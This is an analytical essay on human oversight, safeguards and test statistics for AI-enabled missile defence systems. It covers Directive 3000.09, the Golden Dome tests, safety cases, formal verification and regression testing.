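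The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every attack. With so many friendly flights, even a very small error rate could lead to friendly deaths. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

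Laboratory research also shows that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students who monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong. If a weapons crew did equally badly, its review would stop only about a third of mistaken recommendations to fire.

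Trained crews could do better than students, but training does not fully solve the problem. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that both experts and novices rely too much on automation, and that instructions alone do not prevent it. People can also trust good software too little. In a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a pilot switched off an AI assistant because he thought it would endanger him, according to The War Zone. In DASH-3, participants' trust grew as they used the tools, but one called some of the output "about 80% solutions", so growing trust is useful only if people still check for anything wrong or missing.

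The shootdowns are a biased sample, because a false alarm that a crew correctly ignores seldom leads to an investigation. People have also caught serious errors, including the false American missile warnings of 1979 and 1980. The officers in those cases had several minutes and direct data from other sensors, while the Patriot crew had one minute and mostly the same evidence that had produced the software's error. Review is more likely to work if the reviewer gets independent information, such as an airliner's broadcast position, and enough time to compare it with the track.

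### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and according to a statement quoted by Breaking Defense when the directive was released, it does not prohibit any particular weapon.

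The directive separates weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. It counts as operator-supervised if operators can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A "specific target group" has to be something like one particular flight of aircraft, so an operator's approval to fire at "all cruise missiles" would not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

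Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before the military puts them into service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from it if they are used for "local defense" to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations, ships, aircraft or vehicles that have people in them. The exempt weapons may fire only at materiel targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones.

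The exemption includes networked defence in which the weapon is away from the installation it protects. A Patriot battery guarding a base would easily qualify. It is less clear that "local defense" covers a shield over a whole country, or an orbiting interceptor that hits a missile above the attacker's territory. An exempt system must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those for realistic testing and human judgment.

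The directive also takes into account the harm caused by holding fire. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, and excludes never engaging as an option. For the firing threshold, this means officials must weigh the loss from an unintended engagement against the loss from holding fire, but the directive does not give values for either.

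President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). The deadline was 3 September, so newer wording may already apply. The memorandum also calls for faster adoption of AI and for AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

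CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon. The directive, updated in 2023, excludes systems that "are not weapon systems", and officials might apply this exclusion to fusion or assignment software if a different company supplied the launcher. But the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do once activated, so it could already cover the whole network. Saying so explicitly would prevent each supplier from treating the decision to fire as part of someone else's product.

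The directive requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to catch changes that call for new tests, but this may not always happen. GAO surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on six had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, since the Pentagon has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI was also understaffed, having filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

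### Limits on automatic fire

Engineers can also build limits into the software that apply regardless of a track's score. The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

A no-fire zone is a region, such as an airliner route, where the software may not engage without specific approval. The zone protects aircraft only if the network places them correctly. Suppose an airliner is flying down the middle of a route 10 kilometres wide, 5 kilometres from each edge. With the one-degree pointing error described earlier, a radar 200 kilometres away would misplace the airliner by 3.5 kilometres, still inside the zone. At 400 kilometres the error would be 7 kilometres, and the airliner would appear outside it. The zone therefore needs a margin that grows with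 the possible misalignment. Missiles can also fly through an airliner route, so commanders need a way to lift the restriction quickly.

Another limit is the number of shots the system may take before a person renews its permission. With a limit of ten, a fault that keeps producing false tracks can waste at most ten interceptors between renewals. But firing two interceptors at each of 200 missiles takes 400 shots. If those shots are fired over five minutes, an operator would have to renew permission every 7.5 seconds. With a limit of 50, the operator would renew it about every 37 seconds, which leaves time for a quick check of whether the attack looks real, but a fault could then waste 50 interceptors.

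Automatic mode can also expire after a set time, so that a crew doesn't accidentally leave it on when an attack ends. The display should show which mode is active and whether readying a launcher will make it fire, since Scharre's account of the F/A-18 shootdown suggests that an officer did not realise that it would.

The last safeguard is to stop an engagement that has already begun. An interceptor that averages one kilometre a second reaches a target 20 kilometres away in 20 seconds. On USS Gettysburg, the order to halt took almost five minutes. A person on the loop can prevent a wrongful hit at 20 kilometres only if the stop control is within reach, they may use it without asking permission, and the interceptor can receive the command in flight.

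## What testing can show before a system is trusted

Commanders need to know roughly how often the system is wrong to set a sensible firing threshold or limit on automatic shots. Engineers estimate this through a series of tests that starts with stored data on an ordinary computer and ends with real missiles. The later tests are more realistic, but each trial costs more, so engineers run far fewer trials.

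### From stored data to live fire

Engineers first test a learned model on held-out data, the labelled examples they kept out of training. The test is quick, because a model can label 100,000 recorded tracks overnight. But the score applies only to conditions like those in which the data were collected, and it can fall sharply with a new location or ship, as earlier experiments showed.

The score also becomes less trustworthy if engineers keep using the same examples to compare models. Suppose they test 20 models on the same 1,000 tracks, and every model is really 90% accurate. If the models' errors are unrelated, the best score will be about 92% on average, just by luck. The engineers could correct the figure by testing the chosen model once on a second set of examples that they haven't used before.

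In a replay test, engineers feed raw sensor recordings through the whole processing chain at the original speed. The recordings contain real clutter, gaps and late messages, so replay can reveal false tracks and timing faults. Its main weakness is that the software cannot change what the sensors recorded. If a new tracker would have pointed the radar at a different patch of sky, the recording has no data for that patch.

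Recordings of real attacks are especially useful. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviews US missile defences every year. Its report for the year to September 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, calls the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real events "highly valuable" for improving software and deciding what to add to tests. But the office could not get the Army's data on how well Patriot performs, even though Ukraine has used it against Russian attacks.

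Simulation lets engineers test the system against attacks that nobody has recorded, such as 500 missiles arriving while one satellite is not working. They can vary the attack thousands of times to search for conditions in which the system fails. But the results depend on the simulator's assumptions. A million runs might give a failure rate of 0.1% with almost no statistical error, while the real rate is 5% because the simulator leaves out debris from earlier intercepts.

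Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real computers and radar processors to simulated signals. It can reveal overloaded processors and incompatible messages, but some faults take a long time to appear. An eight-hour test of the 1991 Patriot software would have found the range gate only 55 metres out of place, too small an error for the radar to lose a Scud.

Lockheed Martin recently tested an AI battle manager for Guam's defences in an Army laboratory in Texas. The software combined live data from two existing systems with a simulated attack on the island, examined hundreds of tracks and recommended responses. ExecutiveBiz's *Lockheed Demos AI Battle Manager for Guam Defense* reports the company's statement that the software met all the criteria, but gives neither the criteria nor the number of wrong recommendations. The software's method for choosing shots came from thousands of simulations.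 If the test scenario used the same assumptions about enemy missiles as those simulations, the test could not have exposed mistakes in those assumptions.

Live fire is the only test that shows whether a real interceptor hits a real target. DOT&E notes that safety, security, cost and logistics restrict it. Testers can't fire near a full airliner to find out whether the software would target it. The US Navy tests a ship's last line of defence on a remotely controlled ship, so that missiles can fly at it without endangering a crew. GAO has urged the Navy to decide whether to keep that capability, and the Navy partly agreed.

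Engineers can also run a new system alongside the existing one, giving it live data and recording what it would have recommended, without connecting it to a launcher. This is the best way to measure false alarms, because the system processes ordinary traffic for months, but it may never encounter a missile in that time. Someone also has to establish what each object was. If engineers only count disagreements with the old system, they will miss every case in which both made the same mistake. For most airliners, they can check the results independently against the aircraft's own broadcasts.

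### How many trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A system that fails in 1% of trials has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, and a system that fails more often has a smaller chance. Engineers therefore say that 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which would also depend on what they knew before the test.

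As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a rate below 3/*n*. A few failures raise the number of trials considerably.

| Failures during the test | Trials to support a rate below 1% | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 470,000 |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 | 780,000 |

Live intercept tests cannot supply such numbers. Even if all 20 of the American midcourse system's intercept tests since 1999 had succeeded, they would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 14%. At $200 million to $300 million each, 300 tests would cost $60 billion to $90 billion, a third to a half of Guetlein's estimate for all of Golden Dome.

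Software changes weaken the evidence further. If only the last two of those tests had used the current version, two hits in two attempts would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 78%. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* recommends statistical methods that combine data from separate tests. These help when two versions share most of their parts, but the analyst must assume that the update did not affect what the earlier tests measured. That assumption is reasonable if engineers replaced a display, but hard to defend if they retrained a network, because retraining can change the response to any input.

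A scripted test can also underestimate the failure rate, however often testers repeat it. Suppose the system always works against attacks like the scripted one, which make up 90% of real attacks, and fails against half of the rest. Its real failure rate is 5%, but the test will never show a failure.

Silent running provides much larger numbers. At 45,000 flights a day, a network covering the United States would process 315,000 flights in a week. If it labelled none of them hostile, the simple formula would support a false-label rate below one in 100,000. (Even at that rate, it would mislabel a flight about every two days.)

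But flights are not independent trials, because the same aircraft fly the same routes and one storm can affect hundreds of them. A rough correction divides the number of flights by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of flights in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the week's flights count as about 29,000 independent ones. They then support a rate below about one in 10,000, ten times weaker than the simple formula suggests. If the system made no errors at all, engineers would also have to guess the correlation, since there would be no errors to measure it from.

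### Why working parts do not prove the chain

If a kill chain has five stages and each works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works

0.98⁵ ≈ 90%

of the time. Dividing the chain more finely makes the requirement stricter. Burns, Collier and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions*, split the naval kill chain into 28 functions. If all 28 had to work and each did so 98% of the time, the chain would succeed only 57% of the time. Each function would need to be 99.6% reliable to bring the total back to 90%. A real system has backups for some functions, so this calculation may be too pessimistic.

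An estimate of a kill chain's reliability based on testing each stage separately may be too optimistic, because the same bad conditions can affect every stage. Suppose a chain has five stages, and each is 99.5% reliable on nine days out of ten and 84.5% reliable on the tenth, when there is heavy jamming. Each stage still averages 98%. The whole chain works 92% of the time on average, slightly more than if the stages failed independently, because the failures tend to fall on the same days. On the days with heavy jamming, though, it works only 43% of the time. An attacker who can cause the jamming, or wait for it, will face the chain at that lower reliability.

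Tests of single stages also tend to use clean inputs. A classifier that is 98% accurate on well-formed tracks will probably do worse on the broken tracks that a tracker produces under difficult conditions. To measure the drop in accuracy, engineers have to run the stages together under those conditions.

The Space Force's competition for orbiting interceptors has four "gates", which Guetlein described in August 2026, according to Defense Daily. In the first three, companies settle a design and test components, build hardware that can go into space, and show that it works there. Only the fourth tests the interceptor as part of Golden Dome. An interceptor could therefore pass the first three gates and still fail because the network's tracks reach it too late.

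### What officials have said about the Golden Dome tests

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth watched what he called Golden Dome's "first milestone test" on 24 June 2026. This was presumably the White Sands test that Guetlein later mentioned. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) reports that Hegseth called it a full success. He said a system named Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" many incoming threats. The targets were drones and cruise missiles, and the defences included directed energy.

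His statement leaves the role of people unclear. "Autonomously" suggests that software chose and engaged the targets, but he also praised the "elite warfighters" who worked with it. They could have approved each shot or only watched.

Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, described more modest aims for the first two tests. According to DefenseScoop, they were meant to check software and data links and to stress the system over larger areas than before. Companies without a contract could watch. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year if Congress provided the money.

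In these statements, neither official gave the number of targets, their routes, or how much warning the crews had. If there were ten targets and the system destroyed all of them, the result would support a failure rate below 26% for attacks of that kind, but it would provide no evidence about ballistic missiles. The officials also did not say whether friendly or civil aircraft were among the tracks, so it is unclear whether the system had any chance to fire at the wrong object. They did not identify which parts of the system, if any, used learned models.

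Gibson said the programme wanted "to learn where failure is". A flawless test shows little about that, so results from the harder tests would be more useful, particularly if officials published the failures.

Lt. Gen. Heath Collins, who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that his agency leads engineering, integration and testing for Golden Dome. The agency also develops many of the weapons and sensors that the network will connect. This gives the testers expert knowledge but makes an outside check more important.

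### What the official testers found

In the year to September 2025, the Missile Defense Agency carried out or joined 22 tests, by a count of DOT&E's list. Only three involved firing interceptors. Many of the others were laboratory tests, simulations or tracking exercises. In June 2025, for example, a new long-range radar tracked a real target that resembled an intercontinental missile, but the midcourse system only simulated the intercept. DOT&E observed five of the 22 tests, including one of the three that involved firing interceptors.

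DOT&E found that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce combat. The tests have included too little variety in countermeasures, jamming, debris and the number of missiles. Adversaries are also developing missiles faster than the agency can build matching targets and computer models. DOT&E recommends "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary step by step to measure how performance changes, as well as whether a single target gets through.

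The office's assessment included some positive findings. Missile defences had tracked and engaged Iranian missiles in combat, and a ground test in early 2025 checked updates made in response to problems from the year before. But the office rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because there were too few resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received full funding for one new ship to support those tests and partial funding for a second, but it does not expect both to be fully operational until 2031.

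Simulation remains a serious weakness. Before officials rely on a simulator, independent experts are supposed to compare it with real measurements and decide whether it is good enough for a particular purpose, which is called accreditation. DOT&E reports that the agency's models are getting accreditation faster, but that Patriot still has no accredited model and nobody has validated the models of debris from intercepts. This debris adds clutter just when the defence has to find the next warhead.

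The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) was building a digital simulation of the entire missile defence system but stopped funding it in 2024. DOT&E concluded that it could not fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* (Sherman, 2025) reports that the assessment gap also affects two future interceptors, including the Next Generation Interceptor, a replacement for part of the midcourse system. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) had already found that the agency was testing that interceptor with simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use it.

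Live tests can help validate a simulator, but counting hits is inefficient. Suppose the simulator predicts that 95% of shots will hit, and nine out of ten live shots do. This fits the prediction, but a system that hits only 70% of the time would do at least that well in 15% of such tests. Each flight gives only one hit or miss but thousands of measurements of radar echoes, track errors and delays, so engineers learn more by comparing these measurements with the simulated values.

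Testers also need to be involved early enough to get the data they need. In December 2025, GAO recommended that testers help plan weapons programmes from the start, including their use of digital twins, which are detailed software copies of real systems. The Pentagon agreed but had not finished changing its policies by March 2026.

DOT&E now has fewer people to do this work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require, and its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), 106 of the 126 posts had been filled, and Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45, based on adding up figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265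 to 173, partly because some had ended or merged.

GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. Staff had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise, and lost access to a central store of test data for about two months. Breaking Defense reports a gap in electronic warfare, which includes radar jamming. Staff told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. They have an interest in a larger office, but the loss of posts and data access is well documented.

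Congress asked the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 budget's passage on the effects of the reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the office had not done so by May.

On 30 July 2026, the office also removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine details from them into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Members of Congress argued in a letter to Hegseth, released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that the law requires an unclassified version. The Pentagon's concern is plausible, but outsiders lose one of their few sources on how missile defences perform in tests.

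### Rules for testing AI, and the safety case

The Pentagon issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, in December 2024. Operational testing means trying a system in realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. The manual extends this to learned software, whose performance depends on its data and can change after delivery. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, a month earlier. It covers military AI from planning through to use, and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that it is safe, lawful and ethical.

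Neither document sets a single acceptable error rate for all systems. This is sensible because a wrong label matters less in a maintenance database than in an air defence battery, but it means each project must justify its own limit. British defence projects usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment.

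In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument for a learned model. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system and work out what the model must do to keep them acceptably rare. They then justify the training data, the training method, the tests on data that the developers did not use, and the installation of the model in the larger system. At each stage they record the evidence and the reasoning that connects it to the safety claim.

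For a track classifier, a short version might run as follows.

1. An air defence crew could shoot down an airliner because of a wrong label. Given the other safeguards, this risk is acceptable if the classifier labels fewer than one airliner in 100,000 as hostile.
2. The test data represents the airliners that the classifier will encounter.
3. The classifier labelled none of 300,000 independent airliner tracks in the test data as hostile.
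4. The installed software is identical to the tested version, and a monitor withholds labels in unfamiliar conditions.

The second step is the weakest. Suppose one flight in 10,000 does something unusual, such as making an emergency descent or turning back with a broken transponder. The test data would then contain about 30 such flights. A classifier that labels 5% of unusual flights as hostile would still have a 21% chance of classifying all 30 correctly. Its overall error rate would be five in a million, so the claim would be true in peacetime.

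When a war begins, airports close and pilots change course. If this makes one flight in ten unusual, the same classifier labels one airliner in 200 as hostile. That is 500 times the limit in the safety case, although nobody has changed the software and every test result is still correct.

Engineers could fix the argument by making a separate claim about unusual flights. To support an error rate below 1% for those flights, they would need about 300 examples without a mistake, which would take roughly 67 days of all US air traffic to collect. They could also pay pilots to fly unusual routes. With either method, someone still has to decide which kinds of flight count as unusual, and may overlook the one that matters.

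The monitor in the fourth step solves only part of the problem, because out-of-distribution detectors often miss unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones. In *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions*, Johnson, Miller and colleagues (2021) ask whether any criterion exists for how much training data is enough. They recommend combining better data with other protections such as a manual override and continued checks during operation. For the classifier, this would mean requiring an independent check for an airliner's broadcasts before every shot, so that the safety case does not rest on the data alone.

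### Testing the crew and the software together

A classifier can pass all its tests and still mislead the people who use it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a method for finding such problems during design, before there is anything to test.

Engineers first diagram the steps that the person and the software each take to observe, interpret, decide and act, and mark every point where information passes between the two. For each point, they go through a general list of possible failures, adapt the relevant ones to the system, and trace their causes and consequences through the diagram.

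The software's output might be inaccurate, consistently wrong in the same way, different each time for the same input, or too sensitive to small changes. The software might also misstate its confidence or do badly near the edge of the conditions it was designed for. The person receiving the output might use it as intended, rely on it for something else, deliberately abuse it or ignore it.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. In one failure, the controller can't understand the recommendation in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may start ignoring the recommendations or accepting them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues trace the failure back to two possible causes: unusual data, and a landing order that keeps changing when the input changes slightly.

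On an air defence display, a track's label might flicker between "airliner" and "missile" if its score hovers around 0.5. Engineers could steady the label by requiring a score above 0.6 to switch to "missile" and below 0.4 to switch back, a technique called hysteresis. But this could keep a wrong label on the screen for longer. The inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown thought the label would probably have changed if the crew had waited to fire, and hysteresis might have delayed that correction.

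The method lists things that could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Larwood and colleagues say the list is not exhaustive, and they leave tracing the consequences largely to the analyst's judgement. The method is most useful for deciding what to test. In similar work on air and missile defence in 2021, Cruz and colleagues traced how flawed training data in a ship-defence scenario could contribute both to an enemy attack and to an attack on something harmless. A test that counted only missed missiles would not detect the second kind of failure.

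Testers could measure the crew's contribution by planting false tracks in an exercise and counting how many the crew rejects. If the crew rejected all of 30 false tracks, the result would support a miss rate below about 10% in those conditions. The crew would probably do worse in combat, because people in an exercise expect tricks and are not under fire.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that software meets a requirement for every permitted input. It suits the hand-written rules around a learned model. Engineers could prove, for example, that the software never sends a launch order for a track inside a no-fire zone or fires more than ten interceptors without renewed permission. Testing could check only a sample of such cases. In 1991, an attempt to prove that the Patriot clock's error stayed within a safe limit would have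 failed and exposed the fault.

The proof covers the software's data, however, and not the aircraft, so it offers no protection against a misaligned radar.

Proofs about neural networks are harder. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. Each unit so has two possible states, and 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete in general. But they still verified several properties of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, by ruling out most combinations without examining each one.

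Those networks took only a few numbers as input, such as distance and speed, so engineers could state exactly what the output should be for a given range of inputs. Nobody can define every radar image that shows an airliner that exactly. Engineers usually prove something narrower, for example that changing each pixel of one particular image by up to 1% does not change its label. The proof doesn't cover the same aircraft from a new angle, and if the original label was wrong, it shows only that the network gives the same wrong label after those small changes. Faster proof software would let engineers check larger networks, but they would still have no exact definition of which images show an airliner.

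### Retesting after an update

A new version of a model can have the same average score as the old one and still make new mistakes. Suppose both versions correctly label 98% of 10,000 recorded tracks, with 200 errors each. If they share only 120 of those errors, the new version gets 80 tracks wrong that the old one got right. If most of those 80 are one type of propeller airliner, the update has created a danger that doesn't show up in the average score. Engineers therefore need to compare the versions track by track and rerun the later stages of the chain that depend on the model's output.

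Directive 3000.09 requires such regression testing when autonomous weapons change, but practice can lag behind. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency has updated the software of THAAD, a ballistic missile defence system, in response to real attacks, and that these updates "should undergo appropriate operational testing".

Frequent updates also leave too little time for the number of trials given above. A nationwide system needs about a week of silent running to process 300,000 flights, so if engineers retrained it every week, each version would be replaced just as it finished its test. A regional system that processes 1,000 flights a day would need 300 days. The US Navy's sonobuoy model, which operators retrained in under five minutes, could not go through a comparable test between versions. Skipping that test is acceptable as long as the model only alerts an operator, but it would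 be hard to justify for a model that can trigger a shot.

Most updates can wait while the old version stays in use and the new one runs alongside it without affecting operations. In a war, though, defenders may need to recognise a new missile within hours. Commanders could then let the updated model raise alerts and point sensors immediately, but require a person to approve any shot that depends on the new label until testing is complete.
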